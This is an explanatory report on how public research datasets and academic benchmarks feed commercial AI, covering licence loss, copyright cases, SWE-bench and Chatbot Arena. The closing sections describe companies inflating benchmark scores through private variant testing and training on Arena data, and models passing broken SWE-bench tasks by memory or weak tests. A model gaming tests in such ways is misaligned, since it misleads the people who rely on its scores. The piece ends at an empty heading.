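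### The Pile and Books3

For text, the closest equivalent to LAION-5B is The Pile, which EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, released around the start of 2021. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, describe 825 gibibytes of English text in 22 parts. They wanted more variety than web pages offer, so they added biomedical papers, patents, court opinions, computer code, film subtitles and the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. Seven parts are earlier datasets that they included with little change, so The Pile is partly a derived dataset.

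A list of the parts doesn't show how much each one contributes to a model, because the training program reads some of them more often than others. If part i has size sᵢ and the program reads it eᵢ times, its share of the training text is eᵢsᵢ/Σⱼeⱼsⱼ. These are some of the figures Gao and colleagues give:

| Part | Size (GiB) | Times read | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (from Common Crawl) | 227.1 | 1 | 18.1% |
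| PubMed Central (biomedical papers) | 90.3 | 2 | 14.4% |
| Books3 | 101.0 | 1.5 | 12.1% |
| ArXiv (scientific preprints) | 56.2 | 2 | 9.0% |
| English Wikipedia | 6.4 | 3 | 1.5% |

Common Crawl pages make up more than a quarter of the collection by size but less than a fifth of the text a model is trained on. Wikipedia's share of the training text is roughly double its share of the collection. A developer who published only the names of the component datasets would not disclose these differences.

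Baack (2024) explains in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that EleutherAI also filtered the web pages in Pile-CC, using a classifier trained to recognise pages resembling a sample it considered good. The sample came from pages that Reddit users had shared and voted for at least three times. Baack objects that Reddit's users are a fairly uniform group and include members of toxic communities. Their votes helped to determine which pages The Pile's users would train on, including pages that had never been shared on Reddit.

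Books3 is a copy of the books on Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Shawn Presser, one of The Pile's authors, had made it available. Its files average 538 kibibytes, compared with about 6 for The Pile as a whole, and dividing its total size by that average gives roughly 197,000 books. EleutherAI wanted the books because models need long texts to learn to follow a story or an argument over many pages. Most websites don't have texts that long, and Books3 was much larger than the other book collections in The Pile.

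Several companies reported training models on The Pile or its Books3 collection before authors began to sue over the material. Microsoft and NVIDIA trained their Megatron-Turing model, announced in 2021, on parts of The Pile that included Books3. Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model (2023) lists Books3 and a collection of older books as 4.5% of the training mix. Bloomberg took about half the training text for its financial model, BloombergGPT (2023), from public datasets, including The Pile. None of these models was a mass-market product, and Meta offered LLaMA only for research, but they show that the companies' engineers considered the data good enough for their own large models.

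### Language models built on Common Crawl

Baack's Mozilla study, the broadest count of such use, checked the papers accompanying 47 text-generating language models published between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30 of the models (64%) had used a filtered version of Common Crawl. The true number may be higher, because the papers for some of the others gave too little detail to tell. The list includes both research and commercial models and counts each model once, however many people used it, so 64% is not the share of products that depend on Common Crawl.

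Baack also found that most developers relied on data that someone else had filtered. Two of the most popular filtered versions were Pile-CC and C4. Google researchers made C4 with simple rules. One rule kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. Another removed any page containing a word from a public list of obscene terms, including harmless pages by and about gay and transgender people. A company that downloads C4 inherits those decisions even if it would have made different ones.

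GPT-3, the OpenAI model on which the first ChatGPT was based, is the most important commercial case. More than 80% of the tokens, or pieces of words, in its training data came from Common Crawl, a three-person nonprofit. OpenAI's paper shows that those pages were sampled less often than their volume would suggest, so they supplied 60% of the tokens used in training. By either measure, Common Crawl was the largest single source.

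Researchers kept using Common Crawl partly out of convention. BigScience, an international project that built an open language model in 2021 and 2022, included it partly because leaving it out would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models. Researchers return to familiar benchmarks for a similar reason.

Developers that document their data have continued to use Common Crawl's archive. NVIDIA built much of the training text for its 2025 Nemotron models from it, and the Allen Institute for AI did the same for OLMo 3, released that November. *Common Corpus* (2025) reports that even the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, contains pages from Common Crawl, and that website owners increasingly refuse to let anyone scrape their pages for AI. Common Crawl describes its data as a primary source for many language models, typically after third parties have processed it.

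It is harder to tell whether the largest companies train their models on Common Crawl. Baack notes that Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers. Neither GPT-4 nor Llama 2 came with information about its training data, and the documents that accompanied Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 mention publicly available web data without naming a dataset. But a company that can crawl the web itself depends less on the archive than a start-up does, and losing it would do the company little harm.

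### Face datasets after withdrawal

The makers of a dataset sometimes try to withdraw it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) studied what happened to two datasets that disappeared from their official websites in April 2019. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of photographs of well-known people. DukeMTMC contained video of people walking around Duke University, and researchers used it to develop software that follows a person from one camera to another. For comparison, the study included Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 face recognition dataset that remained available.

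Peng and two colleagues searched for all derivatives of the datasets (modified copies, added labels and models trained on the images) and examined 946 papers that cited the originals or the derivatives. In a 20% sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. If the sample was typical, the full totals would be about five times as high. The researchers regard their counts as minimums because they missed some derivatives.

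Withdrawal failed partly because other people had copies. All of MS-Celeb-1M remained available on two file-sharing and archive sites. The researchers couldn't find the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still contained its images. One of these, a set of cropped images for recognising the same person in different places, had long been more popular than the original video. The makers' explanations didn't help either. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which gave users no reason to stop using it.

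The study counted 41 derivatives of the three datasets. Twenty-one made a new use possible, such as recognising people who wear masks, and seven added labels, some of them for gender or race. Five were cleaned-up versions of MS-Celeb-1M with the mislabelled pictures removed. Cleaning can remove more pictures of some groups than of others, and a company that receives only the cleaned version has no easy way to check whether this happened.

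The evidence on pretrained weights bears most directly on products. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M, but the researchers found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that offered models trained on it, 18 of them under licences that permitted commercial use. They found nine more projects offering ImageNet models on similar terms, although ImageNet is also restricted to non-commercial research and education. Keras and PyTorch, two of the most widely used programming tools for neural networks, come with ImageNet weights that an engineer can load with a single command.

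To find out whether companies use such weights, Peng and colleagues read 14 online discussions in which programmers asked if they were allowed to. One person replied that more or less everyone assumes the conditions on data don't apply to models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Representatives of Keras and PyTorch suggested that commercial use was generally acceptable but wouldn't give an official answer. The researchers call this evidence tentative and anecdotal, and they found no clear sign of commercial use of DukeMTMC. They showed that the weights were easy to get and remained available after the photographs were withdrawn, but they didn't identify a product that contains them.

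### Protein structures and weather records

In some sciences, commercial systems are still trained mainly on public data, and the companies say so. A large company can crawl the web itself instead of using a public archive, but it can't easily repeat half a century of laboratory work or measure the weather of 1985 again.

The Protein Data Bank, founded in 1971, holds three-dimensional protein structures that laboratories around the world have worked out by experiment. Scientific journals generally require researchers to deposit a structure there before publishing it, and anyone may use the data for any purpose. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, described in *Nature* in 2021, on these structures to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

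Most of the examples used to train AlphaFold 2 weren't experimental results. DeepMind first trained a version of the network on the Protein Data Bank and used it to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences. It then trained the final network, drawing three-quarters of the examples from these predictions and one quarter from the experimental structures. The predictions are a derived dataset that depends on the experimental one. AlphaFold 3 was also trained on the Protein Data Bank. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company with the same owner as DeepMind, helped develop it and uses it commercially.

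Weather forecasting has a similar public resource in ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It gives hourly estimates of temperature, wind, pressure and other quantities for the whole globe back to 1940. The centre feeds the available observations into a physical model of the atmosphere, which estimates what no instrument measured, so ERA5 contains some of that model's errors, for instance in rainfall.

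Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, both published in 2023, trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats this 40 times to produce a ten-day forecast. It is trained to minimize the difference between its predictions and ERA5, so it learns to reproduce ERA5's systematic errors about rain.

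ERA5 is released several days after the weather it describes, which makes it unsuitable as the starting point for tomorrow's forecast. DeepMind therefore took a version of GraphCast trained on ERA5 and fine-tuned it on the data that the European centre uses for its daily forecasts. Google now offers forecasts from GraphCast's successors to its cloud customers under the name WeatherNext.

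## Licences and research exemptions when data is reused commercially

Many dataset makers license their data for research only. *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (2019) lists the terms of some common datasets. The licence for Oxford University's RobotCar recordings ruled out commercial use. Nexar, which makes dashboard cameras, let people use its dataset only to enter its competition. The Linguistic Data Consortium limited non-members to non-commercial education, research and technology development, and had a separate clause for anyone about to release a commercial product.

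Dataset makers often don't own what they collect. A team that gathers photographs from the web may have rights in its labels and its selection, but the photographers keep the rights in their photographs. A company that wants to train on the dataset may therefore need both the makers' licence and either the photographers' permission or a legal exception.

### How a research-only condition gets lost

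Dataset curators sometimes state conditions that they leave out of the licence. The curators of CommonPool, a collection of captioned web images that overlaps heavily with LAION-5B, say they intend it for academic research and don't condone its use in deployed models. But they released it under a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use. That licence covers the list of image addresses, not the images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that some people who posted on the project's page mentioned downloading the data for a company. They may have been doing research there, but the licence would have allowed them to build a product.

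Other conditions disappear when someone uploads the dataset to a hosting site. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections that developers use to fine-tune language models. For each dataset, annotators looked for any licence the creators had given to the data, not the accompanying code, and compared it with the label on three popular websites. Depending on the website, 69% to 72% of the datasets had no licence listed. After the annotators searched papers and project pages, only about 30% still had no known licence.

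The audit found 432 datasets that were limited to non-commercial or academic use. Its figures show how each site labelled them:

| Site | Marked as restricted | Marked as open to commercial use | No licence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0 | 58 | 374 |
| Hugging Face | 93 | 122 | 217 |
| Papers With Code | 169 | 7 | 256 |

GitHub's licence labels did not show any of the restrictions on the datasets. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistake the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. They report that 27% of labels on Hugging Face are too permissive, but this figure includes restricted datasets with no label. The more harmful mistake, marking a restricted dataset as open to commercial use, affected 122 of the 1,858 datasets, or under 7%.

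Some of these restrictions came from a company, and researchers passed them on along with their own. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. Mahari and colleagues counted this as a non-commercial condition, although it may not bind people who didn't generate the output themselves. OpenAI's terms made up 12.3% of all the licences they recorded. Among datasets released in 2023, 61% were restricted, compared with an average of 20% in earlier years, and much of the restricted data was text written by a model.

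### Tracing a dataset back to its sources

Even a correctly labelled dataset licence may conflict with the terms of the material in the dataset. *Can I use this publicly available dataset to build commercial AI software?* (2021), by Gopi Krishnan Rajbahadur and colleagues, proposed checking the licence of every source as well as the dataset's own. Their example is CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 tiny pictures. Its makers took the pictures from Tiny Images, a collection that MIT later withdrew. The makers of Tiny Images had found them on the web using search engines. A company that reads only CIFAR-10's own page will not see the terms that applied at those earlier stages. The first version of the study reported that commercial use of five of six popular image datasets risked violating licences. A revision in April 2022 raised this to all six.

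Tracing a dataset's licence and sources by hand is slow, so Kim, Sohn and colleagues at LG AI Research (2025) automated it. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* describes their program, which finds a dataset's licence and sources on the web, then does the same for each source until it finds no more. Starting from 3,612 datasets, the program reached 17,429 datasets, models, websites and tools. The longest chain had 16 links.

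The program gives each item d a score R_c(d) from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk) on criteria such as whether anyone may modify the data. If w_c is the weight of criterion c, the item's own score is Σ w_c R_c(d). To assess a dataset with its whole ancestry D, the program uses the worst score on each criterion:

R_agg = Σ_c w_c · min_{d∈D} R_c(d)

If a dataset scores 5 for modification because its licence is permissive, but one of its thirty sources forbids modification and scores 1, the dataset's combined score for modification is 1, however little that source contributes.

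Judged only on their own licences, 2,852 datasets looked safe for commercial use. When a program also checked their sources, only 605 (21%) still did. UltraFeedback was one that failed. Its own licence is permissive, but its makers used GPT-4, and several sources back it draws on pages from Common Crawl.

Using the other 79% is not necessarily illegal. All 2,852 datasets drew on at least one other source, so the figure doesn't cover datasets made from scratch. The scoring also treats scraped web pages as high-risk because nobody licensed them, but courts in several countries are still deciding when training on such pages needs a licence. The program makes mistakes too. Kim and colleagues tested it on 216 datasets, dividing the number of sources that appeared in both its list and the reference list by the number that appeared in either. The program scored 81% at 29 cents per dataset, while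 trained lawyers scored 64% at $207. An engineer choosing a dataset is unlikely to do better than the lawyers.

### From datasets to models and applications

The publisher of a model chooses a new licence for it, and the developer of an application that uses the model chooses another. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced licences through 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model trained on it, and then to an application on GitHub whose code loads the model. The study grouped the licences by their terms. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache, require little more than a notice. Share-alike licences require anyone who adapts the work to use the same terms, and other groups of licences forbid commercial use or particular uses such as surveillance.

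Permissive terms carried over from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while every group of restrictive licences did so less than 7% of the time. Share-alike terms, for instance, applied to the dataset in 15,678 of the chains linking a dataset to an application, but to the application in only 739. When a restriction disappeared, a permissive licence nearly always replaced it. The terms of Wukong, a collection of 100 million captioned images, forbid commercial use, but none of the 89 models in the sample trained on it kept that restriction.

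In 62.3% of chains, something had no declared licence. ImageNet is a prominent example. Its terms limit it to non-commercial research and education, as Peng and colleagues noted, but it has no licence label on Hugging Face, so the restriction was already out of view before anyone trained a model. Of the 243 models trained on ImageNet, 208 do have a licence label, and the models reach 1,709 applications.

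These percentages mostly reflect a few popular models. One language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has 21 listed training datasets and appears in 1,656 applications. Since each pairing of a dataset with an application counts as a separate chain, this model alone could produce 21 × 1,656 = 34,776 chains, about 15% of the total. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face have declared training data, and Jewitt and colleagues can't tell whether licensing practices are better or worse among the rest.

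A missing label also doesn't always mean that someone broke an obligation. A developer who puts an MIT licence on an application's code may be licensing only that code, which downloads the model separately when someone runs it. It is even less certain that a dataset's licence conditions carry over to a model trained on it. In the Getty case, the English judge found that Stable Diffusion's weights store none of Getty's works. If other courts take the same view, conditions on copying a dataset may not bind someone who holds only the weights. The programmers who told each other that data licences don't cover models may therefore be partly right, although they were guessing.

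Even permissive licences have conditions, chiefly that anyone passing on the work must include the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), an earlier audit by much the same team, found that 96.5% of permissively labelled datasets and 95.8% of permissively labelled models lacked the licence text. In contrast, 74.2% of the GitHub applications included both the text and a copyright notice. Programmers evidently know how to meet these conditions, but the practice isn't yet common for datasets.

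### One company's car photographs

EVOX Productions' lawsuits over two research datasets show how conditions on data use can fail one after another. The company photographs almost every car model sold in the United States and licenses the pictures to dealers and car websites. Both complaints give only EVOX's account, not a court's findings.

EVOX Productions' *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) against Stanford University concerns the Stanford Cars dataset, although some reports say the case is about ImageNet. The confusion may have arisen because Stanford kept 11,364 of the photographs on a server whose name began with "imagenet". EVOX found another 225 on a different Stanford page.

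EVOX alleges that Stanford researchers collected the pictures from car-sales websites for their own project, then published them so that others could check the work. Copies later appeared on the data-science contest site Kaggle and on the websites of the programming tools TensorFlow and PyTorch. The complaint gives one example of commercial reuse. Sighthound, which makes software that reads licence plates, reported that its model got better results than published methods after fine-tuning on Stanford Cars. The report shows that Sighthound trained and tested a model on the data, but not that it sold the model.

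In July 2026 EVOX Productions filed a separate suit against Stability AI, Runway, Hugging Face and DeviantArt, mainly over the English part of LAION-5B. EVOX says it found the addresses of 103,957 of its photographs in LAION's list, all on other companies' websites. The addresses were included even though EVOX's customers had agreed not to sublicense the pictures. One customer, the car-pricing site Kelley Blue Book, also forbids reuse in its terms and uses a robots.txt file to ask automated crawlers not to access the images. LAION asked people to use the list only for academic research, but Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on it, Hugging Face distributed the model's weights, and DeviantArt built a paid service on those weights.

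If this account is right, every party before Stability AI stated some condition, but none of these conditions had any practical effect on the next party. EVOX cites LAION's academic-only statement against the companies, but that statement can't be the basis of its claim because LAION had no permission from EVOX to pass on. EVOX maintains that researchers needed permission too, which is why it is also suing a university.

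The newer case also involves Stanford Cars. EVOX says that Hugging Face hosts a version containing 225 EVOX photographs and that users have downloaded this version at least 90,000 times. Unlike LAION-5B, Stanford Cars contains the image files themselves, so anyone who hosts a copy is distributing the photographs.

### The charge of data laundering

In September 2022 Meta announced Make-A-Video, a system that generates short videos from text. Willison (2022) built a search engine for the ten million preview clips in one of Make-A-Video's training sets, and described it in *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos*. Researchers at Oxford, not Meta, had collected the clips from Shutterstock, a picture agency, for a dataset called WebVid.

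Andy Baio, a writer and programmer who had worked with Willison on a similar tool for LAION's images, published *AI Data Laundering* (2022) the next day. He argued that technology companies routinely used datasets and models from universities and nonprofits. Research bodies can more easily defend copying other people's work, and a company that leaves the collecting to them avoids accountability and perhaps legal liability. Besides WebVid, his examples included Stable Diffusion and MegaFace, a face-recognition dataset that University of Washington researchers made from Flickr photographs and that companies then used.

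Baio's charge can mean that data loses its conditions of use as it passes through research bodies, or that companies arrange this on purpose. The audits strongly support the first reading. The best evidence for the second is Stability AI's sponsorship of LAION, and EVOX alleges that the company paid largely to get training images. WebVid, which the Oxford researchers built for their own work on video search, shows little sign of such a plan. Make-A-Video was also a research demonstration at the time, not a product.

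Licence conditions sometimes get lost at the research stage. Many Flickr users share photographs under Creative Commons licences, some of which forbid commercial use and nearly all of which require credit. Harvey writes in *Creative Commons Biometrics* that makers of face datasets came to treat these licences as meaning "free and legal for all" and often ignored their requirements. A company that took over such a dataset would have had to look up the original terms on Flickr.

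Open datasets can be defended without denying any of this. Researchers outside large companies could examine LAION-5B but not OpenAI's training images, and a company with its own crawler can collect web pages whether or not a university publishes any. Pluralistic's *Podcasting "How To Think About Scraping"* (2023) argues that scraping is essential to scholarship and to journalism that holds companies to account, even when it harms those companies. It also counts some language models as socially useful and cites the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's work on truth and reconciliation in Colombia.

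Molly White, who writes about technology and open access, objects less to AI companies reusing free material than to the danger that they will drain the collections it comes from, benefit from the labour and money behind them, and then control access to what they took. In her view, it hardly matters whether a child learns something from Wikipedia directly or through ChatGPT. A research-only licence is a poor remedy for the danger she describes, because it would forbid harmless uses by small firms and, on the audits' evidence, would seldom stop large firms from doing harm.

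The word "laundering" also suggests that passing data through a university makes an unlawful use lawful, but the law determines whether it can.

### The European exceptions

A 2019 EU directive on copyright allows text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of works to find patterns and other information, under two exceptions:

| | Research exception (Article 3) | General exception (Article 4) |
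|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural institutions | Anyone, including companies |
| For what purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose |
| Can the owner opt out? | No | Yes, in machine-readable form for works online |

Both exceptions apply only to works that the person copying can lawfully access. Under the directive, a body also can't use the research exception if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results, a situation similar to the one Baio later complained about.

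The German photographer Robert Kneschke tested these rules by suing LAION over one picture. LAION had downloaded the picture from a stock-photo agency in 2021, compared it with its caption and added the picture's URL to LAION-5B. The agency's terms, written in English, banned automated programs from downloading or scraping anything on its site.

Kneschke lost in the Hamburg Regional Court in September 2024. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, the court held that compiling a dataset can itself count as scientific research, even if the compiler does no research with it. LAION qualified for the research exception because it gave the dataset to researchers for free. The court considered it irrelevant that companies could train on the dataset too. It also did not accept that a company had the kind of influence over LAION that would rule out the exception.

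The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. It agreed that the research exception covered the download and added that the general exception did too, because comparing a picture with its caption is a way of extracting information from it. The lower court had thought that the agency's ban, written in ordinary English, was probably enough for an opt-out, since software could interpret it. The appeal judges required a form that software could act on automatically, and Kneschke hadn't shown that the agency's wording met this standard in the second half of 2021. Similar wording might support a better argument today, because language models can now interpret terms of use. The judges allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

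The ruling protects LAION's own copying. A company that uses LAION's list has to download the pictures again, so it makes new copies and needs its own legal basis for them. In the EU, because the company isn't a research organisation, it would normally rely on the general exception, which lets owners opt out, but LAION's list doesn't record who has done so. The appeal court also declined to decide whether the general exception covers training a generative model, because LAION's check of pictures against captions came before any training.

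In Europe, a research body can't transfer its exemption to a company, but the company can still benefit from work the research body did under it. LAION, for example, found and filtered billions of captioned images. That work is worth a lot to a company, and the Hamburg rulings don't require the company to pay the photographers for it.

EVOX's complaint would be different under these rules. A robots.txt file is the usual example of a machine-readable opt-out, and EVOX says that it and Kelley Blue Book both have one. But EVOX sued in California, which has no such rule, and it did not sue LAION, which is based in Hamburg.

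### Books3 in the American courts

American law has no equivalent of the research exception and relies on fair use instead. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took and the effect on the market for it. Research counts in the defendant's favour and commercial gain counts against, but neither is decisive. The judge can also reach different conclusions about different copies of the same work.

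Jewitt and colleagues recount that Books3, the collection of pirated books in The Pile, circulated with an MIT licence that the person who posted it had no right to grant for the books. In 2023, the Rights Alliance, a Danish group representing rights holders, had Books3 taken down.

Anthropic downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and later copied millions more books from other pirate sites. Three writers sued, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on books was fair use. But he held that keeping pirated copies in a permanent general library was not, regardless of what the company later did with some of them. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

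Books3 had dropped out of the part of the case that was settled, although Jewitt and colleagues present the settlement as a consequence of the dataset's false label. When Alsup let the writers sue on behalf of others, he limited the group to owners of books from two larger pirate collections, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. The settlement pays roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 of these books. Authors whose books were only in Books3 get nothing from it. The ruling still matters to anyone who downloaded Books3, because it made a company's liability depend on how it obtained its copies. Under that reasoning, getting the copies from researchers who had put them in a dataset would not reduce a company's liability.

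Meta, which had listed Books3 among the training data for its first LLaMA model, won a similar case two days after Alsup's ruling. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found that thirteen authors had not produced evidence that Meta's models harmed sales of their books. He said other authors might succeed with better evidence, and he expected that training on protected works without permission would often be unlawful. Both judges accepted training as fair use on the facts before them, but for different reasons, and neither ruling binds other courts.

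In September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled in a case about a more direct competitor, holding that ROSS Intelligence's use of Westlaw case summaries to train a legal search tool was not fair use. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (*The Rio Times*, November 2026) notes that the larger question of whether AI training is fair use therefore remains open.

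Authors have also sued Bloomberg, NVIDIA, Databricks and Apple over Books3. In the Databricks and Apple cases, the plaintiffs say the companies got the books through RedPajama, a later public collection that included a copy of Books3. If so, the companies' engineers could have trained on the books without visiting the page where Books3 first appeared.

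## Academic test sets as the measure of commercial systems

A company that trains its models on other data can still depend on a research dataset to test them. Several of the best-known tests of commercial language models began in universities. They cost little to run and produce scores that people outside the company recognise.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, describes developers who run benchmarks throughout a model's development to see quickly whether a change has helped. Late in development, a company usually has several candidate versions, each slightly better at different things. A clear lead on a public ranking can tip the choice between them, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025).

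Companies put their benchmark scores in launch announcements, where customers see them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Regulators are starting to use benchmarks too. The EU's AI Act sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, and Eriksson and colleagues expect companies to rely on benchmarks to show that they comply. Companies therefore have reason to spend money on getting good scores. The review by Eriksson and colleagues cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

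### SWE-bench, from Princeton to OpenAI

In October 2023 Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, released SWE-bench, which tests whether a language model can repair real software. Its 2,294 tasks come from twelve open-source Python projects. Each starts from an "issue", a bug report or request that someone had posted on GitHub and a programmer had since dealt with.

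The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the repair, and edits the code. The benchmark then runs two groups of automatic tests that the model hasn't seen. Tests in the first group failed before the programmer's repair and passed after it, so they check whether the model fixed the problem. Tests in the second group passed before and after, so they check whether the model broke anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved about 2% of the tasks.

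OpenAI adopted SWE-bench for its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, as one measure of how well a model could work on its own. A test that understates a model's ability is a safety problem in that role, and OpenAI's staff found tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company worked with SWE-bench's makers to revise it. They had 93 software developers check 1,699 tasks, with three developers for each. They removed any task in which even one developer saw a serious fault, which eliminated 68.3% of them. One rejected task concerned a setting that a program ignored. To pass, a model had to produce a warning in the exact words that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

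OpenAI released the remaining 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new version, up from 16% on the original. Some of the remaining tasks were easier, but the score also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the developers had mainly removed impossible ones.

For the next eighteen months, Verified was the standard measure of progress in AI coding. OpenAI stopped reporting it on 23 February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). At least 16% of the benchmark was therefore faulty, even though it had been revised to remove such faults. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left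 little room for legitimate improvement.

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes, but by OpenAI's count these make up only 4 to 9% of the benchmark. The other passes on broken tasks would have to come from lucky guesses about unstated requirements or from memory.

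The research organisation Epoch AI still runs 484 of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on new models, although its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

### Chatbot Arena, from Berkeley to a $3.1 billion company

Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started in 2023, compares models by visitors' votes instead of an answer key. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Willison (2025) explains in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the votes produce a ranking like the one used in chess, and that investors rely partly on it when investing billions of dollars.

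The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a score R such that the chance of A beating B is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means that voters should prefer the leading model in about 64% of contests, and a lead of 20 points means about 53%. The method accounts for the strength of opponents, so a model can have a fair score without being compared with every other model. It assumes that the contests are a representative sample.

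The Next Web (2026) reports that two postdoctoral researchers, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, turned the project into a company in April 2025 with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Databricks. The company, first called LMArena and now Arena, began selling evaluations to AI developers that autumn. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and LMArena (2026) named the University of California's investment office as one of two lead investors. HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that by October the company was valued at $3.1 billion and its annualised revenue had passed $100 million.

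A government laboratory with nothing to sell to the competitors judged DARPA's speech competitions, whereas Arena's customers include developers whose models it ranks. Developers also use Arena to test models before launch. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 there under the codename "summit".

### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues examined two million Arena contests and argued that private testing distorts the ranking. Between January and March 2025, they found 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. A company could test many variants and publish only the best score.

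The company reports the highest measured score among its N variants, max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N). On average, this is higher than the score of any one variant chosen in advance, even if all N are identical, because each measurement includes random error. To show this, the researchers submitted the same small model twice. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

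In an undated reply, Arena objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is noise. That is true, but a reader of the ranking still sees one copy five places above the other. Arena also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere, the company whose researchers led the study. Still, it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the published policy had not made this clear.

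The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. In one passage, Singh and colleagues put the gain in their simulation at about 100 points for ten variants, and in another at about 50 points for twenty. Arena replied that the simulated gain depends on a spread between variants that the researchers had simply chosen. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive.

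If the measured scores of identical models vary around the true score with a standard deviation of σ, the best of ten will be about 1.5σ too high on average, and the best of 27 about 2σ. The identical copies had margins of error of roughly 20 points, which implies a σ of about 10, so by this rough estimate luck alone would have gained Meta about 20 points with 27 variants. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would need a σ of about 65, and most of that spread would have to come from real differences between the variants.

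Arena says that a good test is meant to find the best variant. This defence is reasonable if the company sells the variant that won. But Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4 quoted the Arena score of an experimental chat version that differed from the model it released. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the company's results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (Branford and Kraft, 2026, *The Benchmark Trap*).

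New votes gradually remove the effect of luck, but by then the company has announced its score. Arena responded by promising that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 votes had come in after the launch.

Arena also supplies companies with data. A developer that connects its model directly to the site can collect every request visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7% and another 41 fully open models shared 8.9%. Arena complained that the 8.9% figure ignores models such as Llama. The two groups' shares add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure of 40.9% for open models.

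To test how much Arena data improves a model, the researchers fine-tuned one on different mixtures of examples. Raising the share of Arena data from 0 to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. Arena correctly points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not hold for human voters. Even so, the experiment suggests that a company can raise its model's score on a test without improving the model much at anything else.

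### What can break between a score and a product

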